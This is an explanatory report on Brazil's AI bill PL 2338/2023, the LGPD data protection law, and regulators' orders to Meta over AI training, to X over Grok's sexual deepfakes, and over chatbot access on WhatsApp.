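# Brazil's AI bill and its regulators' actions against foreign AI firms

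## Brazil as a buyer of foreign AI, and the law it already had

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Its Congress has been working on one, bill PL 2338/2023, since 2023. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it as of November 2026. In the meantime, Brazilian regulators have applied older laws to AI companies, most visibly in their orders to Meta in 2024 and to the social network X, over its chatbot Grok, in 2026.

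Both companies are American, which is typical. Most Brazilians use AI systems from a few US firms, and no Brazilian company trains models that compete with theirs. A Brazilian authority can set conditions on how a firm sells an AI system in Brazil, how people there use it, and what data the firm collects from them. But it has no leading developer at home whose training runs it could inspect or whose engineers it could summon. To learn what happens inside a foreign laboratory, the authority depends on what the company chooses to disclose or what it can obtain by threatening the company's business in Brazil.

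Many Brazilians use foreign AI tools. *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada*, a set of tables from a 2025 online survey by the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br, shows that 47% of internet users aged 16 and over had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, 42% the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp, 30% Google's Gemini and 14% Microsoft's Copilot. Use of Meta AI varies less with age than use of ChatGPT. Among people aged 60 and over, 31% had used Meta AI and 25% ChatGPT, compared with 56% and 63% among those aged 16 to 24. This is probably because WhatsApp shows the assistant to people who would not look for a chatbot themselves.

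Estimates of how many Brazilians use AI vary with the survey method. Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI, but potential benefits remain limited* (2025) reports that 32% of internet users aged 10 and over, about 50 million people, used generative AI. The rate was 69% in the richest class and 16% in the two poorest. These figures come from in-person interviews in homes between March and August 2025. An online survey of people over 15 produced a higher figure for ChatGPT alone, probably because it reached keener users. Use also seems to have grown since the Cetic.br survey. In December 2026, Santiago's *IA faz parte da rotina de mais da metade dos brasileiros* (2026) reported on a survey in which AI was part of the routine of more than half of Brazilians.

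### The data protection law

The main law Brazil already had is Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), the general data protection law, known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, and is not a law about AI. But its broad definition of "processing" includes collecting, storing, using, extracting and passing on such data, so it plainly applies to a company that trains a model on people's posts and photographs.

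Under Article 3, the law applies to a foreign firm if any one of three conditions is met: the processing takes place in Brazil, its purpose is to offer goods or services to people in Brazil or to process their data, or the firm collected the data there. The firm's home country and the location of its servers make no difference. Data count as collected in Brazil if the person was in the country at the time. A company in California that copies the posts of users in São Paulo to train a model in Texas is therefore subject to the law, even if the users are not Brazilian citizens.

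Rules for foreign firms have little effect if the authorities cannot serve those firms with legal notices. Article 61 lets the authorities notify a foreign company through whoever runs its branch or office in Brazil, whatever the company's own contracts or bylaws provide. This works well for a firm with a Brazilian office, but a developer that has Brazilian users and no office is subject to the same duties and is much harder to serve.

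Once the law applies, the firm needs a legal ground for each use of the data, from a closed list of ten in Article 7. Two matter most for AI training. The first is consent, which must be free, informed and tied to a definite purpose, and which the firm must be able to prove. The second is "legitimate interests", which lets a firm use data for a purpose of its own without asking the person, unless that person's fundamental rights outweigh the purpose. AI developers have a reason to prefer legitimate interests, since asking millions of users for consent is slow and many would refuse.

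Under article 10, however, a firm relying on this ground must have a legitimate and concrete purpose, use only the data strictly necessary for it, and be open about what it is doing. The article also refers to people's legitimate expectations, which is a difficulty for AI training because someone who posted a family photograph in 2012 could hardly have expected it to be used to train a commercial model. The regulator may ask the firm for an impact report, which describes the processing, its risks and the safeguards against them.

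The fact that the posts were public does not help the firm much. Article 7 waives consent for data that people have themselves made manifestly public, but their rights and the law's principles still apply. Anyone who reuses public data must consider the purpose for which the data were made available, and reuse for a new purpose is lawful only if that purpose is legitimate and specific. How far this permits the mass copying of public posts is open to argument, because the text offers support to both developers and regulators.

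For two kinds of data Congresso Nacional set stricter rules:

- Sensitive data are those on racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, union membership, health or sex life, together with genetic and biometric data. Article 11 has its own list of grounds for these, and legitimate interests is not on it. The firm needs specific, separately given consent, or else one of a few necessities such as a legal duty, health care or the prevention of fraud. The same rules cover any processing that *reveals* sensitive data and could harm the person.
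- Data on children and adolescents may be processed only in their best interest, under article 14. For children, though not for adolescents, the article also requires the specific consent of a parent or guardian, which the firm must make reasonable efforts to verify.

These rules are hard to follow when training a model on social network posts, which often mention illness, faith, politics and other people's children. A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to filter out such material or explain why the stricter rules do not cover it.

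Another provision, Article 20, comes close to regulating AI itself. It gives people the right to ask for a review of decisions a machine alone has made about them, for example on credit or employment. The firm must explain its criteria on request. If it refuses on grounds of trade secrecy, the regulator may audit the system for discrimination.

### What a breach can cost

The fine for a breach is at most 2% of the company's or its group's revenue in the previous year, net of taxes and counting only revenue earned in Brazil, with a cap of R$50 million per infraction. The cap limits the fine once Brazilian revenue exceeds R$2.5 billion, so a group with R$10 billion in Brazilian revenue would pay at most 0.5% of it per infraction. Daily fines, which are meant to force compliance, have the same cap. Several infractions in one case can each carry a fine, so the total may be higher, but these are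 small sums for the largest technology companies.

The other penalties in article 52 are potentially more serious. The regulator can publicise the breach, block the data or order the firm to delete them. It can suspend a database or data processing for up to six months, renewable for another six, and it can ban a firm from some or all data processing. A ban on processing would effectively close down the Brazilian business of a company whose services run on its users' data. But the regulator can order a suspension or ban only after imposing a fine, publication, blocking or deletion in the same case, and every sanction requires a procedure in which the firm can defend itself. The law dates from 2018 and makes no provision for a model that a company has already trained on data it is ordered to delete.

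### The regulator

The ANPD, formerly the National Data Protection Authority and now the National Data Protection Agency, applies these rules. It began work in November 2020 and gained the power to impose sanctions in August 2021. It can investigate and audit firms, demand impact reports, issue regulations, and negotiate commitments with a company to end a dispute. Under article 15, a firm must also stop processing personal data if the ANPD orders it to because of a breach of the law.

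The ANPD's quickest tool is the preventive measure, an urgent order that halts a practice before the investigation is finished. The ANPD used one against Meta in 2024. The measure is not among the sanctions in article 52. It is attractive because training a model may take months while a sanction case can take years, so the data would have been used long before the case ended. However, the LGPD requires the ANPD to intervene as little as possible when it restricts private firms.

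Only the ANPD can impose the LGPD's penalties, and on data protection its powers prevail over those of other public bodies. But people can also take data complaints to consumer protection bodies, and they can sue for damages individually or collectively. Senacon, the National Consumer Secretariat in the Ministry of Justice, can therefore also act, as can the MPF, the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, which can investigate companies and take them to court. A foreign AI firm may face all three authorities over the same conduct.

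On 17 September 2025 the president turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency by Provisional Measure 1.317, a type of decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress confirms it. *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Congresso Nacional, 2026) confirmed the change. According to the ANPD (2026), it kept its initials and its link to the Ministry of Justice, but it now falls under the general law that governs federal regulatory agencies and has autonomy over its decisions, administration and finances. It now also enforces a 2025 law on children's safety online and has new tasks under two 2026 decrees, one on internet platforms and the other on violence against women online.

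The 2026 law also gave the agency a career service with 200 specialist posts, which Congress paid for by abolishing vacant clerical jobs elsewhere in government. Officials in the new service may close premises, seize equipment and call in the police if someone obstructs them. These strong powers are of no use against a data centre outside Brazil, such as one in Virginia.

Staffing has been the ANPD's weak point from the start. The agency had 50 staff in 2021 and 157 in 2025, according to slides it prepared in December 2025. *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), a critical account of the agency's first six years, puts the number at 412 by October 2026. Most of the growth therefore came in about a year, and much of it is provisional, because 188 of the 412 were on loan from other public bodies and 171 were temporary. The agency had yet to substantially fill its own career service,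 and 28 of the 36 sanction cases it had opened since 2020 were still pending. Its planned rules on AI were also unfinished, so companies had to work out what they could do with Brazilian data from the general wording of the LGPD.

### How a bill becomes law, and where this one came from

An AI law would fill some of these gaps, but it has to pass both houses of Congress. A bill starts in one house and goes to the other for review. In each house, committees usually examine it first, and a legislator chosen as rapporteur writes a report and often a complete replacement text. If the second house approves the bill unchanged, it goes to the president. If the second house rejects it, the bill dies. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which makes the final decision on the amendments. The president can veto all or part of the result, and Congress can override the veto.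 In 2019, for example, the president vetoed the LGPD's powers to suspend and prohibit data processing, and Congress restored them.

The first AI bill to pass either house was PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, which the Chamber approved and sent to the Senate. The Senate rapporteur's report, *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Gomes, 2024), describes a bill of ten articles that set out principles and guidelines and left regulation to the existing authorities in each sector.

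In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Between 30 March and 7 December 2022 the commission heard 54 speakers at twelve public hearings, held an international seminar and received 103 written submissions. Its final report ran to more than 900 pages and included a draft law.

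In 2023, Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023, a bill based largely on that draft. Its 45 articles proposed rights for the people affected, duties that depended on risk, and penalties, whereas the Chamber's text had offered principles. Because Pacheco filed it as a new Senate bill and not as an amendment to PL 21/2020, the Chamber became the reviewing house, and any changes it made would go back to the Senate for the final decision.

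Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, records that the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, warned that excessive or premature regulation could hold back innovation and argued for flexible rules that could keep up with the technology. The Senate set up the committee in August 2023 to consider Pacheco's bill together with the other AI bills before it. That October and November, the committee heard 83 speakers, including members of the commission of jurists and people from industry, agriculture, finance, the courts and civil society.

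## Orders to Meta and X under existing law, 2024 to 2026

### Meta and the training data

In June 2024 Meta announced a change to its privacy policy. From 26 June it could train its generative AI on its users' publicly available information, including texts, images, audio and video. Brazil had 102 million active Facebook users. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so anyone who objected had to opt out.

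The ANPD opened an inspection on its own initiative. On 2 July its board ordered Meta to immediately stop training on Brazilians' personal data and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. Because this was a preventive measure, the board needed to show only a potential breach and a risk of serious or irreparable harm.

The board had four grounds, according to *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis of the case by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The most far-reaching concerned legitimate interests as a legal basis for using personal data. The board found that this basis did not cover public posts and pictures that might reveal sensitive data, such as a person's politics, religion or sexuality. Even for other data, the board thought people could not have expected Meta to train a model on what they shared, because most had posted for friends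 and family, some of them long before the policy changed.

The other three grounds were about how Meta had gone about it:

- Meta told EU users about the change by email and in its apps. Brazilians could learn of it only by looking in Meta's online privacy centre. People who had no account, but whose data might appear on the platforms anyway, were even less likely to find out.
- Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form, which EU users did not. The ANPD had already recommended in 2021 that Meta bring its privacy policy fully into line with the LGPD.
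- The policy did not explain how the training was in the best interest of children and adolescents, and it contained no measures to reduce the risks to them.

Meta had already built better notices and an easier form for EU users, which helped the ANPD because Meta could hardly argue that they were impractical in Brazil.

Meta asked the ANPD's board to lift the order or, failing that, to allow more time. On 10 July the board upheld the order because Meta had promised improvements without giving a date for them or evidence that they were in effect. But it extended the original deadline of five working days for Meta to certify that the training had stopped. The board accepted that confirming this in time was "technically unfeasible", and did not publish the reasons. The ANPD was relying on Meta's own certification as proof that the training had stopped.

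In mid-July Meta also suspended generative AI tools it already offered in Brazil while it negotiated with the ANPD. The regulator's order covered training and did not require Meta to remove the tools.

On 30 August the board accepted a compliance plan from Meta and let the training resume, except on the data of people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began, and to give both users and non-users a direct link to a shorter opt-out form. It also promised to replace identifying details with codes before training and to guard against attempts to re-identify people. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Meta also had to rewrite its privacy notice and the banners on its privacy page.

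Under the order, Brazilians got roughly the notice that Europeans had received, an easier way to opt out, and an exclusion for minors. The order did not settle whether companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data. The ANPD left that to the full inspection, which continued after August 2024 and apparently had not produced a published final decision by late 2026. The board also did not say whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' public posts before 2 July, or what should happen to any model trained on them. Its decision did not explain how Meta would keep minors' data out, which is harder than excluding the accounts of under-18s because adults also post pictures of children.

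The daily fine probably had little to do with Meta's cooperation. If Meta had ignored the order for all 59 days from 2 July to 30 August, it would have owed at most R$2.95 million, or about US$530,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Its worldwide revenue in 2024 was about US$164.5 billion, so it took in that amount in less than two minutes. A long dispute in a large market and a possible ban on processing data were bigger threats to the company.

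### Grok and the sexual deepfakes

Meta could satisfy the ANPD by providing notices and a form and by filtering its data. The case against X concerned an AI system's output, and X had to change the product itself.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X, where users can give the @Grok account instructions and it replies publicly. At the end of 2025, many users had it turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated more than 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show minors. *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026) covers the Brazilian response up to mid-February.

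In early January the governing Workers' Party, the left-wing deputy Érika Hilton and the consumer institute Idec asked the MPF to investigate Grok and suspend it in Brazil. X's Brazilian subsidiary, X Brasil, wrote to the Ministry of Justice that @Grok was an account like any other and subject to the same rules. It admitted that its safeguards had failed. The ministry's digital rights secretariat took the admission as proof that X had released the service with "a design defect" and called for joint action by the authorities.

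On 20 January the MPF, Senacon and ANPD issued a joint recommendation, a formal warning that carries no penalty of its own. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on internet use, generally makes a platform liable for what users post only if it disobeys a court order to remove it. The three authorities doubted that this protection applied to Grok. They considered X a co-author of the images, not merely their host, because users write the instructions but a tool that X provides makes the pictures. The Supreme Court had also held in 2025 that article 19 was partly unconstitutional and that platforms had a duty of care to prevent the mass circulation of content involving especially serious crimes, including those against women and children. That ruling was still open to appeal, and X later argued that the authorities were enforcing it too early.

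The authorities also drew on consumer law, which requires suppliers to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. X's rules banned non-consensual nudity and the sexual exploitation of minors, so offering a tool that readily produced both could count as misleading advertising. Each authority could therefore apply its own law to the same conduct without needing a law on AI.

They asked X to do three things:

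- stop Grok immediately from making sexual images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission, in every version and subscription plan;
- set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X;
- enforce its own rules urgently and show that it was meeting its duty of care.

By then, the ANPD's inspectors had tested the fixes X had announced and found them insufficient. They could do this because anyone with an account can try a chatbot, whereas in the Meta case no outsider could check whether training had stopped. A regulator in an importing country can therefore police what a model produces more easily than what a company trained it on.

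Idec thought a recommendation was far too weak and compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". X's next letter, on 27 January, gave some support to this criticism. X Brasil argued that it, its parent company X Corp and xAI were separate legal entities, that xAI operated the @Grok account, and that X Brasil had neither the technical nor the legal means to intervene in the platform. If the authorities had accepted this, the only company within their reach would have been a local subsidiary that could not change the platform, because the other two were American.

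The regulators could answer the separation argument with Article 11 of the Marco Civil, which applies Brazilian law to a foreign company if it offers its service to the Brazilian public or if a member of its group has an establishment in Brazil. In their joint recommendation, they had already pointed out that X met both conditions. Yasmin Curzi, a legal researcher at the University of Virginia, told Dias that the argument was very weak, since X promotes Grok and both companies profit from it. Mariana Valente, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that Brazilian courts had long rejected such arguments. In 2024, when X refused to obey a Supreme Court order to suspend accounts, the Court blocked the network throughout Brazil and had X's fines paid from the bank accounts of Starlink, another Musk company. The Court used much stronger powers than those in the joint recommendation,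 but its actions made the threat of further action credible.

In its letter, X also claimed to have solved the problem. It said that on 20 January, almost three weeks after the @Grok account posted an apology, it had blocked all users worldwide from generating non-consensual images of real people. It also said it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. These numbers are small compared with 3 million images, although the counts may not cover the same material. The authorities replied that X had supplied no technical reports or other evidence for its claims and that their own preliminary tests still showed failures. Reuters also found failures when six of its reporters submitted photographs of themselves in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January. Grok made sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts.

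On 11 February the three authorities followed their recommendations with orders, requiring X to put safeguards in place immediately and prove within five days that it had done so. From February X also had to report every month on the posts it had removed and the accounts it had suspended, and to supply verifiable figures, including response times. If the failures continued, X would face daily fines and lawsuits, including claims for damages.

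The ANPD was still inspecting Grok in August 2026, and the case had no final outcome. The authorities do not appear to have imposed the daily fines by then. X restricted Grok, but Brazil deserves little credit for the worldwide block, which X dates to the same day as the joint recommendation. The Brazilian orders also required X to provide proof and report regularly. They came only after the images had spread, and Valente noted that no Brazilian law explicitly required a company to test such a tool before releasing it.

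### The 2026 decrees and the monitoring of chatbots

On 20 May 2026 the federal government issued two decrees that address many of the issues in the Grok case. Decree 12.975 adds to the rules that implement the Marco Civil. It requires internet companies to run reporting channels, act on notices of criminal content, control fraudulent advertising and take care to prevent serious crimes on their services. Decree 12.976, on online violence against women, prohibits the use of AI to create or alter intimate images of another person and requires platforms to remove intimate content published without permission. The ANPD enforces both decrees.

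In August 2026 the agency planned two monitoring exercises, each due to end by November. One examines how the platforms of eleven companies, including X, Meta, TikTok and Discord, are carrying out the decrees and the 2025 law on children's safety online (ANPD, 2026). The other concerns AI and is the broadest check Brazil has planned on foreign chatbots. It covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot, DeepSeek and Perplexity, and the Apple and Google app stores (ANPD, 2026). Grok is left out only because of the inspection already under way.

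In this exercise, companies answer a questionnaire in Portuguese, preferably with "yes" or "no" and a short justification, and explain what filters and blocks they use to prevent non-consensual intimate images. The app stores must say how often Brazilians downloaded certain image-making apps between April and July 2026 and who is responsible for those apps. The ANPD then intends to question the makers of enough apps to cover at least 95% of those downloads. It will not examine individual images or complaints. The ANPD may pass a company's case to the sanctions department if the company answers late, does not answer, or gives answers that suggest a breach.

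The ANPD lists Google, Meta and Microsoft under Brazilian subsidiaries with local tax numbers, but it lists no subsidiary or tax number for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Perplexity. It plans to write by post to firms with a known address in Brazil, email the others, and publish an official notice if neither works. This lets the agency question a developer that has no Brazilian office, but collecting a fine from one would be much harder.

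Outside these exercises, the agency suspended live streams on Discord before turning to other platforms and AI tools, Panho reported in August in *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (2026). In late November, the ANPD, the Ministry of Justice and the Federal Police were also checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, as reports of child sexual exploitation rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

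### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has also intervened in the market for chatbots. In October 2025 Meta's WhatsApp announced new business terms that would bar AI providers from offering general-purpose chatbots through the app from 15 January 2026, though Meta's own assistant would have remained. Two chatbot firms, Luzia and Zapia, complained that this could close the Brazilian market for AI services in messaging apps, because so many Brazilians use WhatsApp.

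CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend the new terms on 12 January. Meta appealed within CADE and, because an appeal does not suspend such an order, also asked a court to suspend it. Meta argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that AI developers did not need WhatsApp to compete. On 4 March CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected the appeal. It found that excluding every outside AI tool would be disproportionate and that the order only preserved the existing situation. The tribunal gave Meta five days to comply, according to its minutes.

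Meta readmitted the chatbots but charged for their messages. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update* puts the fee at US$0.0625 per message from 11 March. A chatbot that sent one user 20 messages a day would owe Meta US$1.25 a day, which a free service could hardly afford. Meta argued that the order did not forbid charges and that the fee was commercially reasonable. CADE rejected this argument in April, reasoning that a high enough price can shut out rivals as effectively as a ban. It kept in place a fine of R$250,000 a day until Meta restored access without additional charges.

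The daily fine is five times the one the ANPD set in 2024, though still small for Meta. CADE had the advantage of being able to check compliance easily. It only had to see whether rival chatbots worked on WhatsApp on the old terms, and the rivals had a strong incentive to report a breach.

### Fines and the enforcement record

On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million on ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, for processing the data of children and adolescents without a valid legal ground. The violations involved both registered accounts and the feed that people can watch without an account. ByteDance must also delete the data it collected unlawfully. The case was not about AI, but it is the best measure of what the ANPD can impose under the LGPD.

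The ANPD counted five violations, for which the LGPD allows fines of up to R$250 million in total, so ByteDance's penalty was about 61% of the maximum. ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's board. As with Meta, the changes to the service may matter more than the fine. Under a separate compliance plan, ByteDance agreed to give users under 16 the strictest privacy settings by default and to stop showing advertisements in Brazil to people without an account.

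Such sanctions are rare. By Queiroz's count, the ANPD had opened 36 sanction proceedings in six years and concluded only eight, fewer than two a year since it gained the power to impose sanctions. At that rate the remaining 28 would take about 18 years, although the agency should work faster with its larger staff. Urgent orders can be much faster. The ANPD stopped Meta's training six days after the new privacy policy took effect, whereas it fined TikTok in August 2026 over findings its inspectors had set out in 2024.

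## The AI bill the Senate passed in December 2024

The orders to Meta and X dealt with what the companies had already done, whereas PL 2338/2023 would add duties that apply before an AI system reaches the market, with heavier ones for riskier uses. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), shows that only four senators registered votes against it. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that a group of popular artists followed the vote. They had a stake in it because the bill would make AI developers pay for the works they train on.

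The final text, which the Senate added to the bill's file on 19 December (Senado Federal, 2024), has nearly 80 articles, up from 45 in the original. It leaves many deadlines, formats and exemptions to later regulation.

### Whom the bill binds

Article 4 defines three roles. A developer builds an AI system, or has one built, to offer or use under its own name. A distributor makes a system available for others to use. A deployer uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. The definitions cover both free and paid systems. Under Article 18, a deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes a developer, with a developer's duties.

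Article 1 exempts private, non-economic use by individuals, systems solely for national defence, services that only store or carry data, and research and testing before a product's release. Tests under real conditions are not exempt.

The bill applies to the development, deployment and use of AI systems in Brazil and does not distinguish between Brazilian and foreign providers. A foreign company that opens its chatbot to Brazilians has put it on the Brazilian market, so the company must meet the duties tied to market entry. It is less clear whether the bill covers work done entirely abroad, such as training. The LGPD has one article on when it applies to foreign firms and another on how to notify them. The first 68 articles of the bill, which contain the duties and penalties, have no equivalent of either and do not require a developer abroad to appoint a representative in Brazil.

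### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 13 bans some uses outright. Nobody may develop or use an AI system in order to:

- induce people to harm themselves or others, or exploit their vulnerabilities with that effect;
- judge from people's personality or past behaviour whether they are likely to commit crimes;
- produce or spread material showing the sexual abuse of children, or make it easier to create.

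The article also bans autonomous weapons and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities. Its ban on real-time biometric identification in public places has wide exceptions, including searches for missing people, the recapture of fugitives and, with a judge's permission, some criminal investigations.

Developers must take measures to prevent others from using their systems for these purposes. A company in X's position would therefore have to stop its chatbot from making sexual images of children. Article 13 does not mention sexual deepfakes of adults, which were most of what Grok produced.

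High-risk uses are legal but bring extra duties. Article 14 lists twelve, including hiring and dismissal, student admissions, access to essential services, medical diagnosis, driverless vehicles, court work and border control. Many entries have qualifiers, so a driverless vehicle, for instance, counts only if it may put people's physical safety at significant risk. A system also falls outside the list if it performs a narrow procedural task or does not influence the decision. The text is inconsistent on crime prediction, because Article 13 appears to ban some of the profiling that Article 14 permits as high-risk.

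Regulators can add high-risk uses under Article 15, after public participation and an analysis of the likely impact. Article 13 has no such procedure for new bans. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), a set of proposals from a coalition of civil society groups, treats the list of bans as able to grow but not shrink. The coalition also wanted to reword Article 12, on how firms classify their systems. It feared that large corporate groups would leave risky development to small companies, which have lighter duties, and buy those companies later.

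### What changed before the vote

The Senate's temporary committee extended its deadline five times, and its text incorporated 85 amendments, according to *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework and Cybersecurity* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The most disputed change came in the last days, when the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed AI systems in internet applications from the high-risk list. That category covered the algorithms social networks use to recommend content.

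Senators Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had asked for this in amendments. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the committee's 5 December meeting, gives Gomes's reasons. He thought the entry was too generic and feared that its imprecision could harm freedom of expression. Brasil de Fato reported two days before the meeting that Google and Meta, which both run services of this kind, had been resisting the bill. The minutes do not show whether either company had asked for this change.

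Gomes also deleted an article that tied generative AI to the integrity of information, and he removed risks to that integrity and to the democratic process from the criteria for classifying more uses as high-risk. Humberto Costa, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, told the meeting that the issue concerned those who produce information with AI, not those who spread it. He thought someone who pays for an AI-written article should get reliable information. Rogério later asked who would have the power to decide which information had "integrity", and warned of a "ministry of truth".

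The deletions made possible a deal between government and opposition. According to Brasil de Fato, that deal let the committee approve the text without a roll call. Government senators said they would reopen the matter on the Senate floor, but on 10 December the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes, and the Senate rejected the remaining floor amendments.

Regulators could still try to put recommendation algorithms back on the list, because harm to the development of children and adolescents remains among the criteria in Article 15. But a new Article 77 guards against readings of the law that restrict free expression, and a platform would surely cite it in court.

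### Duties for high-risk systems

The bill gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. For high-risk systems, Article 6 adds the right to have the result explained, to challenge it and to have a human review it. The explanation must be free and in simple language.

Under Article 18, deployers of high-risk systems must document their use, keep records that reveal errors and discriminatory results, test for reliability, and record how far humans supervised the results. Developers must test for safety, record how the system operates, reduce bias, and give deployers the information they need to meet their duties. The bill qualifies all these duties with "reasonable efforts" and the state of the art.

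The developer or deployer that introduces a high-risk system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before it goes on the market (Article 25), and must keep the assessment up to date. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. A company that later discovers an unexpected and significant risk must immediately tell the regulator and the other firms in the chain.

Industry complained mainly about the cost of the bill's requirements. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) opposed the bill alongside Google and Meta. A CNI lawyer and a vice-president of a US technology trade association spoke at a Senate hearing on self-regulation in September 2024. Izalci Lucas, a former science and technology secretary, said he had focused on keeping limits on innovation out of the text.

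Gomes conceded much to industry. He made the preliminary assessment, in which a firm judges the risk of its own system, voluntary for most systems, and he cut impact assessment requirements that he considered excessive. Regulators may waive duties in some cases, must set different criteria for small firms and start-ups, and must run supervised test environments for new products. Companies may write codes of conduct, which count in their favour if they face a penalty. By 5 December Gomes was able to thank CNI, the São Paulo industry federation and the banks' federation for signalling their agreement with parts of the text. He rejected further cuts to the assessments, saying the committee had already loosened the rules considerably.

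Civil society groups see these concessions as gaps. A firm that never classifies its system may not notice that the system is high-risk, and the regulator may learn of it only after a complaint. The right to human review also depends on the context and the state of the technology, and Article 8 waives human supervision where it would take disproportionate effort, if the firm adopts effective alternatives. Costa wanted stronger protection for workers. He described a future in which machines run personnel departments and people lose jobs, or fail to get them, without knowing why. Gomes rejected the amendments on labour, including one of Costa's, and left the matter mostly to guidelines for the government.

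### General-purpose and generative AI

A general-purpose model can't be classified by a single use, so the bill has separate rules for its developer. Article 29 makes the preliminary assessment compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems, and the developer must consider the uses it can reasonably expect and any "systemic risk". Article 4 defines systemic risk as potential harm with a significant impact on fundamental rights. It sets no threshold, such as a number of users or an amount of computing power, so companies could argue at length about which models pose such a risk.

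If a system does pose systemic risk, Article 30 requires its developer, before selling it, to:

- describe the model and document its tests, its foreseeable risks and the risks that remain;
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- write instructions that other developers and users can understand;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources.

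These duties also apply to open-source models and to models that customers access over the internet. They take effect when a model is sold, so a foreign firm cannot avoid them by training its models outside Brazil. But regulators may simplify or waive them.

Article 19 also requires AI systems that generate images, text, sound or video to mark the output with an identifier, as far as the technology allows.

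### Incidents and liability

Article 42 requires companies to report serious incidents, such as danger to life, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or grave violations of fundamental rights. The duty begins only once regulators have set the deadline and defined what counts as serious. Regulators may then order the company to reverse or limit the damage.

The bill creates no new general rule on who pays for harm. Consumer claims remain under the Consumer Defence Code, which generally makes suppliers liable without proof of fault, and most other claims remain under the Civil Code. A judge applying the Civil Code must consider how autonomous and risky the system was. Article 37 gives victims the most help by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes the case too hard to prove.

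### The regulators and the penalties

Article 45 authorises the government to set up the SIA, a national system of AI regulation that the ANPD would coordinate. Existing regulators would write and enforce the detailed rules in their own sectors. The ANPD would issue general rules and regulate any sector that has no regulator, but it would not rank above the other regulators. A permanent council would coordinate the work, and a committee of experts would give scientific advice.

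The fines have the same ceiling as those in the LGPD. Regulators could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, even permanently, or bar a company from processing certain databases. Unlike the LGPD, Article 50 does not require them to impose a milder sanction first. A company that put AI to a banned use would face at least a fine and a suspension of its activities. The article also lets the ANPD take preventive measures, like its 2024 order to Meta, before a case ends.

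### Payment for training data

Under Article 62, developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used, subject to trade secrecy. Owners may forbid the use of their works (Article 64), and a company that uses them must pay (Article 65). Owners can negotiate directly or through collective bodies, and the payment should reflect the size of the AI company and how far its output competes with the originals. Universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies may mine works without paying if their purpose is not commercial and no AI company controls them.

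Only copyright owners resident in Brazil, or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent rights, can claim payment. An American publisher could not collect payment unless the United States adopted a similar rule.

The creative industries had lobbied for this chapter since at least April 2024, when Pro-Música Brasil (2024) and other bodies wrote to senators asking for prior authorisation as well as payment. The bill grants payment, but Article 64 seems to leave it to owners to object to the use of their works. Senator Mecias de Jesus, in *Emenda*, proposed letting developers use protected works without payment as long as their main aim was not to reproduce the originals, but the committee kept the duty to pay. Marcos Rogério agreed that creators deserved protection but thought the rules belonged in the copyright law, where they would be less likely to conflict with it.

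The two sides met again at the Chamber's hearings in 2025. One set of slides published by the Chamber argues that a machine learns from works during mining and does not copy them. The slides also warn that start-ups as well as large companies would bear the costs, and that detailed disclosure could expose the datasets and methods that give small firms their advantage. They propose that developers name only the database they used.

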